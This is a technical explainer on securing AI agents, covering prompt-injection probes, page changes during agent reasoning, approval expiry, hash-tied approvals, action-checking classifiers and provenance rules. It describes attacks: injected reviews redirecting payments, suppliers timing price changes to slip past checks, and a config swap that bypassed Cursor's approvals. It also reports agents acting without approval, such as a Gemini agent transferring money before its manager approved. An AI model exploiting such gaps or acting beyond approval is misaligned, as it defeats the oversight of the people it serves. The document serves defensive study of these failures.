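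### Rendered page, token sequence or activations

Even with careful normalisation, the operator must still choose which representation the check reads. A picture of the page is close to what a person sees, while the token sequence and the model's activations (internal states, which kNNGuard also reads) are closer to what the model uses.

| What the check reads | What this can reveal | What it still misses |
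|---|---|---|
| The page as a browser displays it | Text inside images, and misleading layout | Hidden text and invisible characters that the model receives |
| The final token sequence | Shortening, invisible characters and unexpected control tokens | Meaning that only the model recovers from encoded text, and the content of images |
| The model's activations | Signs of an attack in the form the model has processed | Attacks unlike the training examples, or ones designed to avoid the probe |

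When an agent works from screenshots, the model reads the rendered page, so the check needs the same screenshot at the same size. Many browser agents use both screenshots and text. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser environments with attacks that reached the model through screenshots or through the page's text. A check on only one of these would have missed attacks in the other. A check can also compare the text visible in the screenshot with the extracted text. This finds hidden text, but it also raises false alarms on text that is hidden for legitimate reasons.

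For text, checking the final token sequence is more reliable, because no later step can change it before the model runs. Simple rules can check the tokens directly, for example by counting control tokens. A separate classifier usually can't read these tokens, because it has its own vocabulary. The software has to turn them back into text, which the classifier then splits into its own tokens.

### What activation classifiers can detect

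Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A probe needs no converter or tokeniser of its own, since the model has already processed the text.

Probes also require very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

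A production system built for Anthropic runs a probe on every conversation and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and used about one-fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,700 hours. Part of the benefit comes from combining the two scores, which works better than using either alone because the probe and the larger classifier make different mistakes.

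This system looks for users seeking dangerous information. So does the cyberattack detector that Google DeepMind developed in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that probes can fail on long inputs even though they have access to every token. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Averaging the scores of windows has the same weakness.

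The selected probe averages scores within stretches of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, even though it was trained only on short ones. Another design missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Errors fell further when a full language model checked the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, but the margins of uncertainty were wide.

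#### Probes for prompt injection

Kale and Vishwanath studied probes for prompt injection, using six open models in AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications for testing agents. Probes trained in the usual way had a near-perfect AUROC, between 0.97 and 1.00. But a simple classifier that had no access to the model or the text reached 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers, such as the position in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. In this benchmark, injections arrive at predictable moments and make the text longer, so a probe can score well by learning those patterns.

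To separate the attack from the patterns that accompany it, one study compared each attacked moment in a task with the same moment without the injection. The usual probes flagged a median of 80% of these clean moments in applications they had been trained on. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding similar examples to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%.

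That makes a large difference to checking time. Suppose 1% of tool outputs contain an attack and every flagged output goes to a slower second check. At the default cut-off, the usual probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, and the retrained one would send 74,000. At one second per output, the second check would take 88 hours with the usual probe and 21 hours with the retrained one.

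With a stricter cut-off, the retrained probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the usual probe. Most of the improvement came from a better method of fitting the classifier, which reached 91% without the new examples. The new examples mainly reduced false alarms, but they only partly did so for formats they didn't include. At the default cut-off, the retrained probe still flagged 49% of harmless notices that imitated a to-do note or a system message.

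The probe performed worse in applications outside its training data. At the default cut-off, it flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the usual probe flagged 95%. The office manager's firm would therefore benefit from recording clean purchases made with its own assistant and using them to train the probe and set the cut-off.

Better training data also helped a simple classifier that used word counts and no activations. It distinguished the benchmark's attacks from clean text at least as well as the probe did. But on new applications, without resetting the cut-off, it caught 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for the probe. An ordinary text filter may be enough for a firm that can tune it on its own traffic.

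Detecting an injection is also different from detecting that the model has obeyed it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) scores successful and unsuccessful attacks separately, and doesn't count a model as compromised if it merely quotes or refuses an instruction. In Kale and Vishwanath's new applications, the agent had ignored most of the attacks that the retrained probe missed. A high overall miss rate can therefore exaggerate the danger, while a probe that detects every injection may interrupt many tasks that the agent would have completed safely.

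#### Results from a deployed product, and the remaining limits

Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool results in many of its products, and Kale and Vishwanath cite this as an example of the approach. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 against an automated attacker that made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking on, the probes reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18%. For the older Opus 4.8, the share fell from 7.03% to 2.09%. But at least one attempt still succeeded against Opus 5 in four of the 40 scenarios, so an attacker who can try repeatedly may get through.

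In tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, the benefit was less clear. The success rate fell from 0.54% to 0.25% with extended thinking, but rose from 0.39% to 0.43% without it. That rise was one more successful attempt out of 2,800, which Anthropic couldn't distinguish from noise.

Operators can build such probes only if they have access to the model's internals, so a firm that rents a hosted model has to use whatever checks the provider offers. A firm that runs its own model has to retrain the probe whenever it changes models, because the same activation values may mean something different in the new model. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test the probe against attackers who adapt to it, and they cite earlier work showing that such attackers can make activations look harmless.

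Anthropic says that classifiers and probes influence how an agent tends to act but don't limit what it can do, so a probe doesn't replace the limit inside the payment tool.

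## Keeping a verdict valid until the agent acts

A content check can read all of a supplier's page, in the form the model reads, and correctly return "allow", but the verdict may be out of date by the time the agent pays. The price may have risen while the model was reasoning, or a manager may have approved the order the day before. A verdict about a price, stock level or account balance can become wrong even if the text the check read hasn't changed. However, a classifier's correct finding that a stored text contains no injection remains true as long as the text stays the same.

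### Pages that change while the agent is reasoning

Jiang and colleagues define a browser agent as vulnerable if its action refers to a different target by the time the agent carries it out. They trace the problem to the lack of an atomic operation, which would check and act in a single step so that nothing could happen in between. The browser handles the agent's clicks like any others, and the page's scripts keep running while the model reasons.

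The researchers tested ten popular open-source agents on 14 cases. Nine cases used pages built for the test, which changed on a fixed schedule. The other five used real sites: the home pages of eBay and Amazon, a share price on Yahoo Finance, the Bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap, and a shared Google spreadsheet.

| Kind of change | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | A subscription pop-up covers the link the agent is about to click | 5 | 7 of 10 |
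| Data | A ticket price rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

All ten agents failed every data and expiry case. The three that resisted interface changes (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) find a button through the page's structure. Their click reaches the same button even if it has moved, and usually fails if the button is gone. The other seven click at screen coordinates, where an advertisement may have appeared in the meantime. One of them, Midscene, also reads the page's structure, but this didn't help because it still clicks at coordinates.

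The test shows that these agents don't notice changes, but not how often real pages change at a bad moment, because the pages built for the test were designed to change while the agent was reasoning. In two of the real cases, the agent had to report a price that updates every few seconds, and an outdated answer counted as a failure. An agent that reasons for ten seconds can hardly avoid that.

### Checking again just before the action

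Jiang and colleagues then added a second check immediately before each action. While the model reasons, two functions built into the browser record changes to the page's structure and text, to attributes that affect what an element does, and to the size of visible elements. Once the model has chosen an action, the software carries it out only if no changes were recorded. Otherwise, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

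They tried this on a sample agent from OpenAI, running each of the 14 cases ten times and counting a case as failed if any run went wrong. All 14 cases failed without the extra check, and none failed with it. Warning the agent in the system prompt to watch for page changes made no measurable difference, since it still acted on an old observation. The extra check added less than 0.05 seconds to each turn of the loop, where the model typically spends 5 to 15 seconds reasoning.

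A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click. To see whether anyone could exploit it, the researchers ran two sets of 1,000 trials with page changes timed to fall in that gap. Two changes got through in one set and three in the other.

The share of harmful changes that got past the check fell from 100% to 0%, but this figure doesn't show how many tasks the agent completed. An agent that always stopped would also score 0%. The paper acknowledges that advertisements and other moving parts of a page can trigger needless stops, but doesn't measure how often they do. On a share-price page that updates every few seconds, an agent that needs ten seconds to decide might never get to act.

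A narrower comparison would help. Before ordering the pump, the software could compare only the seller, item, price and button, and ignore a new review on the page. But someone would have to list in advance everything the action depends on. If the list left out the delivery charge, the software would miss a change to it.

Even a complete comparison covers only what the browser has received. In the study's ticket example, the page that opens after the agent clicks "buy" doesn't display the latest price. A shop's server can likewise raise the price of the pump without updating a page that is already open. A check in the browser would miss the increase, so the payment tool still has to compare the order amount with the limit.

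### Gaps between tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench to study the gap between successive tool calls. They started from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo and removed the prompt-injection tasks and those with only one tool call, which left 66. They then read the correct sequence of calls for each task and labelled 56 as vulnerable, meaning that a change between two calls could invalidate the later one, not that anyone had attacked the task.

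They tested three defences, alone and together, on an agent driven by GPT-4o.

| Defence | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences | From 55 to 53 | Tasks, out of 66, for which the agent's plan was vulnerable according to hand labels |
| Automatic detection of risky sequences | 25% at best | Share of vulnerable sequences that the detector flagged |
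| Merging two calls into one tool | From 1.70 to 0.07 seconds | Average time between the two calls, in the Slack tasks only |
| All three together | From 12% to 8% | Executed runs that contained a vulnerability, by a count the paper doesn't explain |

The abstract describes the 25% as detection accuracy, but the results section gives it as a true-positive rate, so the detector missed three-quarters of the vulnerable sequences. That rate is for the benchmark's reference sequences, and it fell to 14% on the sequences the agent planned. The AUROC values, 0.62 and 0.57, are about what a yes-or-no detector with these true-positive rates would score if it raised no false alarms, but only about ten tasks were safe and could have produced one. The detector used a list of risky pairs that GPT-4o had drawn up from the tool descriptions. It had no access to the user's request, which often determines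 whether a later call depends on an earlier one.

The fall from 12% to 8% is harder to interpret. If 55 of 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable, it is unclear why only 12% of executed runs were. The 12% may cover only the runs that the automatic detector flagged. At a true-positive rate of 14%, it would flag about eight of the 55, and eight is 12% of 66. In that case, the real share of vulnerable runs would be much higher than 12% or 8%. Either way, if the base is 66 tasks, the improvement is about three tasks, too few to show that the combination works.

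The timing result is more convincing because it follows from the design. A merged tool reads the data and acts on it in one operation, without returning to the model in between. This removes the slow step, but also the model's judgement at that point. Merging therefore suits conditions a developer can write as code, such as "order the pump if the total is at most $600", but not decisions such as whether the delivery terms are acceptable.

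### How much a shorter gap helps

Suppose that the supplier's page changes at random, once every ten minutes on average. If changes are independent of each other and of the agent, the chance of at least one change during a gap of *g* seconds is

1 − e^(−*g*/600).

The chance that the page changes is 0.28% during the 1.70-second gap and 0.01% during the 0.07-second gap. Over 10,000 purchases, the page would change during the gap about 28 times with separate calls and about once with a merged tool. For a browser agent that reasons for ten seconds, the chance is 1.7%, which falls to 0.02% if only the 0.13-second gap remains.

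These figures apply to accidental changes. A dishonest supplier can see from its server when the agent read the page and choose when to change it. This is easy if the gap is ten seconds, but with a gap of 0.13 seconds the supplier would have to predict when the model will finish reasoning. Jiang and colleagues calculate that if the reasoning time is equally likely to fall anywhere in a known range, an attacker's best chance of hitting the gap is the length of the gap divided by the width of the range. For a gap of 0.13 seconds and a range of 10 to 15 seconds, this is 2.6%, more than 100 times the chance of an accidental change. The rate in their trials was 0.2% to 0.3%, well below this limit but still about ten times the accidental rate. A supplier that deals with thousands of agents can also make thousands of attempts.

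Shortening the gaps between software steps makes little difference if the run has to wait for a person's decision. OpenAI lets developers save a run that is waiting for approval and resume it later. If the manager answers after an hour, the formula gives a 99.8% chance that a page that changes every ten minutes on average will have changed.

### Approvals with an expiry time

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied how quickly correct approvals become wrong when nobody is attacking. They used simulators of five self-adaptive systems, which adjust their own settings while running, including a network of wireless sensors and a system that assigns jobs to servers. In each simulator, they took actions that were acceptable when proposed and tested whether they were still acceptable eight simulator steps later. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals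 had expired by then. The length of a step differs between simulators, so these percentages can't be used to rank the systems.

They also measured how often the correct verdict changed in either direction as the delay grew. In the simulator of a self-repairing online marketplace, the rate roughly doubled, from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a faster check would help there. In two other simulators, including the sensor network, the rate was already close to 48% after one step and then hardly rose. Cutting the delay from eight steps to one would gain almost nothing in such a system, because conditions change faster than even a one-step check.

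Their remedy gives each approval its own expiry time. It estimates how long the approval will stay valid as

*h* = min(*h*(max), *m* / *v*),

where *m* is the distance between the current value and the limit, *v* is a running average of how much the value has changed per step, and *h*(max) is a fixed upper limit. If the pump costs $580, the limit is $600 and the price has lately moved by about $2 a minute, the approval would last ten minutes. At $598 it would last one minute. If the action comes later than that, the system uses a fallback instead.

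With this rule, the share of expired approvals at eight steps fell to between 0% and 1.8%. A system can also reach a low rate by refusing more actions, so the rule's effect on performance matters too. The paper reports that effect only for the sensor network, where the rule eliminated expired approvals without lowering the system's average performance score of −960. A fixed deadline for all approvals lowered the score to −1,200. This result is promising, but it comes from a single simulator. The main experiment also assumed that every initial approval was correct. In a separate test on the sensor network, four language models acted as judges, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later. Some of those actions may have been unacceptable when they were approved.

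An expiry time based on recent changes gives little protection against a dishonest supplier, who can keep the price steady for a week and then raise it at once. Shraga and colleagues' broader proposal is more useful for agents. They suggest that each approval should record the data and action it covers, when the observation behind it was made, a rule for when it expires or needs renewal, and a safe fallback. Doing nothing isn't always a safe fallback, but it usually would be for the pump, because the assistant can ask the manager again.

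Some approaches count an approval's age from when the content was observed, rather than from when the verdict was issued. This matters for web pages because the copy a check reads may already be hours old when the check begins.

### When the check and the agent fetch separately

Some deployments give a scanning service only a page's address. The service and the agent then load the page separately, so their copies can differ.

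An agent's web tool may return an old copy of a page. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the web tools of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in the autumn of 2026, using pages on their own servers so that they could log every request. The tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI often answered from a stored copy, including one fetched for a different customer. After a page changed, OpenAI's tool kept using the old version for about 30 minutes, and the other two kept it for a day or more. They largely ignored the page's own instructions on how long a copy may be reused. Google's tool fetched the new test pages afresh each time.

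A scanner that loads the supplier's page now could therefore approve today's version while the agent reads yesterday's, which might include a malicious review that the supplier has since deleted. The supplier's server logs wouldn't show which version the agent used, because even after OpenAI's tool had fetched an updated page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still reflected the old one. Anthropic's tool returns each page's exact text and retrieval time, which the operator can check. The other three tools returned no retrieval time in these tests.

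The content received also depends on the type of client. For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026), Zhang fetched 7,293 pages in October 2026 with both a plain download tool and an automated browser. When the browser received a page's main content, the plain tool's copy was unusable 11.4% of the time. Most of these unusable copies were empty frames that a script would have filled, bot tests, or pages with less than half of the content. The browser's copy was unusable for 6.5% of the pages that the plain tool received properly. A language model labelled the pages, and a review of a sample suggests that it labelled somewhat too many as unusable, but differences between the clients are clearly common.

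If a website sends a scanner a bot check instead of the requested page, the scanner will find no prompt injection and may return "allow" for a page it never received. It should instead report that it has no verdict. Zhang found that simple signs, such as very short text or a redirect to the home page, identified 86% of unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 5% of usable ones.

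*Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) describes malicious pages that show a harmless version to visitors that appear to be security services. It proposes running the check inside the user's own browser session, where the page has much less information to tell the check from an ordinary visit.

Fetching once avoids all these differences. The browsing tool loads the page, saves it where only the pipeline can write, and gives that copy to both the check and the model. If the agent needs a newer version, the tool fetches it and the check runs again. With a provider's web tool, the operator can't control the fetch, but checking the text the tool returns serves the same purpose.

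### Approvals tied to a name

If a system approves something, such as a tool, a file or a pending payment, but records only the item's name, anyone who can change what that name refers to can change what the approval permits. File names on Unix have this problem.

Cursor, an AI code editor, had this flaw in how it handled MCP servers. According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), versions up to 1.2.4 asked users to approve a server's configuration once. Someone with write access to the shared project could later replace the command, and Cursor would run the new one without asking again. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) explain in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor had tied the approval to the entry's name, not its content. They reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. Cursor now asks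 for approval again after any change to the configuration, even an added space.

Researchers don't always recognise such flaws as time gaps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found only two in the time-gap category. Four others dealt with threats to MCP, which Rashidi considers another form of the same problem because in both cases a system relies on a state it validated earlier.

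As with tool descriptions, the software can compare a configuration's hash with that of the approved version before each run. This detects changes only to the data that was hashed. If the configuration runs a script, someone can change the script without changing the configuration or its hash. To detect that, the software would also have to hash the script and anything it loads.

Actions that exceed the scope of an approval are a more common problem than changes made after it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories in which a product did something lasting that the user's approval or the operator's policy didn't cover. In five, the approval remained valid after a change to a script, a path, a configuration entry or something similar. In the other twelve, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded, which didn't require any later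 change. Comparing hashes would have helped in those twelve only if the hash covered everything the action would do.

The same paper compares how agent frameworks connect an approval to an action. LangChain's approval component matches answers to pending tool calls by their position in a list. OpenHands runs every pending action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the policy or the outside state when the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up a decision tied to the particular call and to a fingerprint of its arguments, so an approval to pay $580 wouldn't cover a payment of $640. But the fingerprint depends only on the arguments, so it wouldn't change if the supplier replaced the pump with a cheaper model at the same price.

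*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that when several requests are open at once, software that keeps only one "current request" can apply a person's answer to a request that the person never saw. It recommends giving every request its own identifier and refusing answers that match no open request.

An approval can also come too late. In *Bank-World* (2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, a manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent, a Gemini model, then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800 and asked for a new approval. About three minutes later, with that request still pending, it transferred the $51,800. The manager approved the new amount three minutes after the transfer, but the benchmark gave the agent no credit because the task required approval first. An auditor who checked only whether an approval for $51,800 existed would have missed the violation.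 The record therefore has to include the time of the approval, and the transfer tool has to check for a valid approval before it sends the money.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes such a check for browser agents. The software stores the recipient and amount that the user approved. Just before the browser sends the request, the software compares these with the values in the outgoing data. If either value differs, the software stops the action and asks the user again. This works regardless of how or when the page changed.

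### Checks that finish after the tool has run

A check can also fail because it starts too late or takes too long. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the Agents SDK runs input checks in parallel with the agent by default, so a check may flag an input only after a tool has run. Developers can set the check to finish before the model starts, which OpenAI recommends when starting the agent first would be too costly or risky.

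Suppose the check takes 2.0 seconds, the model takes 1.2 seconds to decide on a payment, and the payment takes 0.3 seconds. In parallel mode, the payment finishes after 1.5 seconds, half a second before the check blocks the request. In blocking mode, the payment would finish after 3.5 seconds, and only if the check allowed it.

As a compromise, an agent that can do harm only through a few tools can start reasoning at once, while those tools wait for the verdict. If the payment tool waits, a harmless purchase takes 2.3 seconds and a blocked one never reaches the bank. The developer has to identify every tool that needs to wait, including tools that only read, because a request to fetch a web page can carry confidential data out of the firm.

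Checks on individual tools are a simpler option for the function tools they cover, because OpenAI's kit runs a tool's input check before the tool and lets the check reject the call.

Human decisions can come too late in the same way, even when the user is asked the right question. Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before version 1.0.111. When a user opened an untrusted project, code from the project could run before the user had said whether to trust it. A second flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious project send out data, including secret keys, before the user had answered.

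### Choosing a remedy

The remedies protect different things, so the choice depends on what could change.

| Remedy | What it protects | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch once and pass on the stored copy | The text that the check and the model read | Facts in the text, such as the price, go out of date | Storage, and a new check for every new copy |
| Tie the approval to a hash | The exact data that a person or check approved | Anything outside the hashed data can change | A new approval after every change, however small |
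| Check again at the moment of use | The facts that the action depends on | A change in the short gap that remains | Some delay, and needless stops on busy pages |
| Merge the check and the action | The condition and the action together | The service that runs the merged step may be dishonest or may apply the wrong condition | The condition has to be written as code, and the service has to support it |

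A prompt-injection classifier's verdict depends only on the text, so the stored copy is usually enough. Running the classifier again just before the payment would add little if the text hasn't changed. In a design that relies on fresh data, it could do harm, because a classifier that takes two seconds gives the data two more seconds to change. The last check before an action should therefore be a quick comparison of a few values.

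Hashes suit tool descriptions, configurations and approved payments, where any change deserves attention. They work poorly on whole web pages, which change constantly for harmless reasons. The software should put payment data into a standard form before hashing it. Otherwise the same payment with its fields in a different order would produce a different hash and trigger a pointless approval request, and a manager who receives many of these may stop reading them.

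Merging the check and the action into one step gives the strongest protection against changes between them, but browsers don't yet support this for agents. Jiang and colleagues propose a browser function that would take an action and a condition, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. They also suggest letting an agent briefly freeze part of a page. Until browsers offer something similar, agents can merge the two steps mainly where they can call a service directly.

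For the pump, the browsing tool would fetch the page once and give the stored copy to both the classifier and the model. If the manager has to approve the order, the record would contain the supplier, the item, the highest acceptable total and an expiry time. The payment tool would ask the shop for the current total just before paying and compare it with that record. If the shop accepts orders with a maximum price, the assistant would include one, so the shop's server checks the price and takes the order in a single step. An honest shop would then refuse the order at $640. A dishonest one could accept it and charge $640 anyway, so the payment tool should authorise a charge of no more than $600.

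## Checking actions and answers before they take effect

A tool call is structured data, so the payment tool can compare an order total with a limit. A check can also compare the recipient and item named in the call with what the office manager asked for. This makes a proposed payment much easier to judge than a 10,000-token page.

### What a proposed action shows

Suppose a sentence in a review on the supplier's page causes the assistant to propose paying $580 into an account that isn't the supplier's. The injection classifier scanned the whole page but missed the sentence, which looked like an ordinary customer comment. The tool and the amount fit the request, so a $600 limit would let the payment through. A check that compares the recipient's account with the supplier's account in the firm's records can block the payment, regardless of what led the model to propose it.

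Checking actions also helps when there is no attack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about a check in the company's coding agent, lists four causes of dangerous actions: the agent is overeager, makes an honest mistake, follows an injected instruction or pursues a goal of its own. A filter on incoming text helps only with injected instructions, while a check on the action can block dangerous actions from all four causes. In one example, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the one with the closest name, which could have been someone else's.

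However, checking an action alone works only if the action itself specifies what it will do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) contrasts a call that sends an email, which has a recipient and a text, with a click at a point on the screen. The same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is displayed there. If the assistant buys the pump by clicking "confirm" in a browser, the click contains neither the recipient nor the amount, so the check has to read the data the browser is about to send.

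Operating system commands are also hard to judge, because their effect can differ from what their wording suggests. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) cites a March 2026 bug in Claude Code, in which the permission rules checked only the first command in a chain against the list of forbidden commands. Anthropic's newer check uses a language model instructed to treat a chain as one action and to judge what a script would do when it runs.

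### Partial by accident and partial by design

A classifier that stops after 512 tokens unintentionally skips the rest of a longer page, even though its verdict is supposed to cover the whole page. Other checks are deliberately shown only part of the input, because a judge that reads untrusted text can be steered by it. If a second model reads a malicious review while deciding whether to approve an agent's payment, the review may persuade that model as well as the agent.

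Withholding the page from the judge is reasonable if the verdict concerns only the payment. The four conditions for relying on an "allow" then apply to the tool call. The check must receive every argument in the form the tool will receive, and the call must not change afterwards or bypass the check. The page still needs its own check, because the model reads it and may repeat its false claims in an answer. The documentation should state what the payment check doesn't receive and what covers it instead, so that an operator can tell the limit is deliberate.

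### Chrome's check on agent actions

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design of this kind for Chrome's agent. The model that plans the agent's steps reads web pages, so an injection can reach it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and vetoes any that don't serve the user's stated goal. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and tries again, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

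The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. The text may still reach it indirectly, because the planner has read the page and could copy words from it into the action. Parker doesn't specify which fields the metadata contains. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) still describes the critic as reading only metadata.

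Both articles explain the design, but neither reports how often the critic blocks a harmless purchase or approves a bad one. Google tests the agent against automatically generated malicious sites and uses the attack success rate to guide changes, but the articles don't include the figures.

Besides the critic, Chrome uses another classifier that checks every page for injections while the planner works and can stop actions based on a page it flags. Before a purchase or payment, the agent is supposed to ask the user for permission or let the user complete the step.

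### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, a classifier based on Sonnet 4.6 makes most of these decisions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool outputs because hostile text enters through them. It also withholds the agent's messages because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

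When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it became worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The user's messages are therefore necessary, just as a check on the pump purchase would need the manager's request to determine whether a $580 payment is correct.

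Claude Code allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder without sending them to the classifier. Users can review and undo those edits through version control. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first has flagged.

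| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Dangerous actions allowed, of 52 real overeager ones | Dangerous actions allowed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also clears some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

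Blocking an action does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts a human for input.

### Whether the check has enough context

One objection is that a check can't judge an action properly without information about what led to it. The classifier in auto mode can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a database from one it made up. In the pump example, a similar check would have the manager's request and the proposed payment, but couldn't verify that the page gives a price of $580.

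Parker replies that the critic has less context but also a simpler task, since it only approves or rejects. Anthropic argues that the missing text rarely matters. If a file contains an instruction to send secret keys to an outside address, the action is wrong regardless of the file's contents, because the user never asked for it. This argument is convincing for actions far outside the request, but much weaker for an action that resembles the request and has one wrong detail, such as the payee's account number.

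Later changes to auto mode partly support the objection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including whether a code repository is public or private. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

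The added context consists of facts about the environment, so the classifier still doesn't read the tool outputs. The office manager's firm could likewise give its check the supplier's account number from the accounting system, which would supply the missing detail without exposing the check to the reviews.

An independent test by Trajectory Labs is weak evidence for the check, because almost no attacks succeeded even without it. In auto mode, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. With no permission checks at all, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%.

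### Rules based on where a value came from

Auto mode's classifier can't trace a value to its source, but CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, records the source of every value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL builds on his earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task from the user's request without ever reading untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data but can't call tools.

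For the pump, the privileged model would write a short program before anything loads the supplier's page:

1. Fetch the page.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the price on it.
3. If the price is at most $600, pay that amount to the supplier's account in the firm's records.

A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source. The price came from the page, so it and anything the program calculates from it count as untrusted. *SPA* (2026) explains that the tags also record who may receive each value. Before each tool call, a rule checks the tool, the arguments and their tags. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the rule then allows or denies the call and returns a reason.

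The firm might allow an amount taken from the page if it is within the limit, but require the recipient's account to come from the manager or the firm's records. If the account number came from a review, the system would block the payment regardless of the review's wording. In Willison's example, the program sends a reminder to an address it found in an email. The address counts as untrusted, so the system can ask the user before sending unless the address is already on a trusted list.

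#### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. They switched off the rules on tool calls, leaving only the separation of planning from untrusted data. This separation alone cut the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The benefit depended on the model. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL.

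The separation lowers task completion because the privileged model must write its program without first reading the data. On a different benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

Adding rules has a larger downside. *Language-Based Agent Control* and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) each compare CaMeL with and without its rules on part of AgentDojo.

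| Tasks | Completed without rules | Completed with rules | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack messaging, four models (*Language-Based Agent Control*) | 13 to 17 of 21 | 4 to 6 of 21 | None, with or without rules |
| Banking, two models (Garby and colleagues) | 67% and 71% | 37.5% for both | 5 of 622 without rules, none of 588 with them |

In the banking tests, the rules eliminated the few remaining attacks but cut completed tasks by almost half. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. All three comparisons come from developers of competing systems, and SecureClaw had to adapt CaMeL's software to run it, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They all point to a large drop in completed tasks, however.

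Much of this loss depends on how strict the rules are. A rule that no untrusted value may influence a payment would block the pump purchase, because the price comes from the page. The firm has to write a narrower rule, and *SPA* notes that CaMeL's guarantee depends on such hand-written rules being correct and complete. Each rule also applies to a single call, and *CaMeLoT* notes that CaMeL has no natural way to express a requirement about the whole run, such as every payment eventually leading to a receipt.

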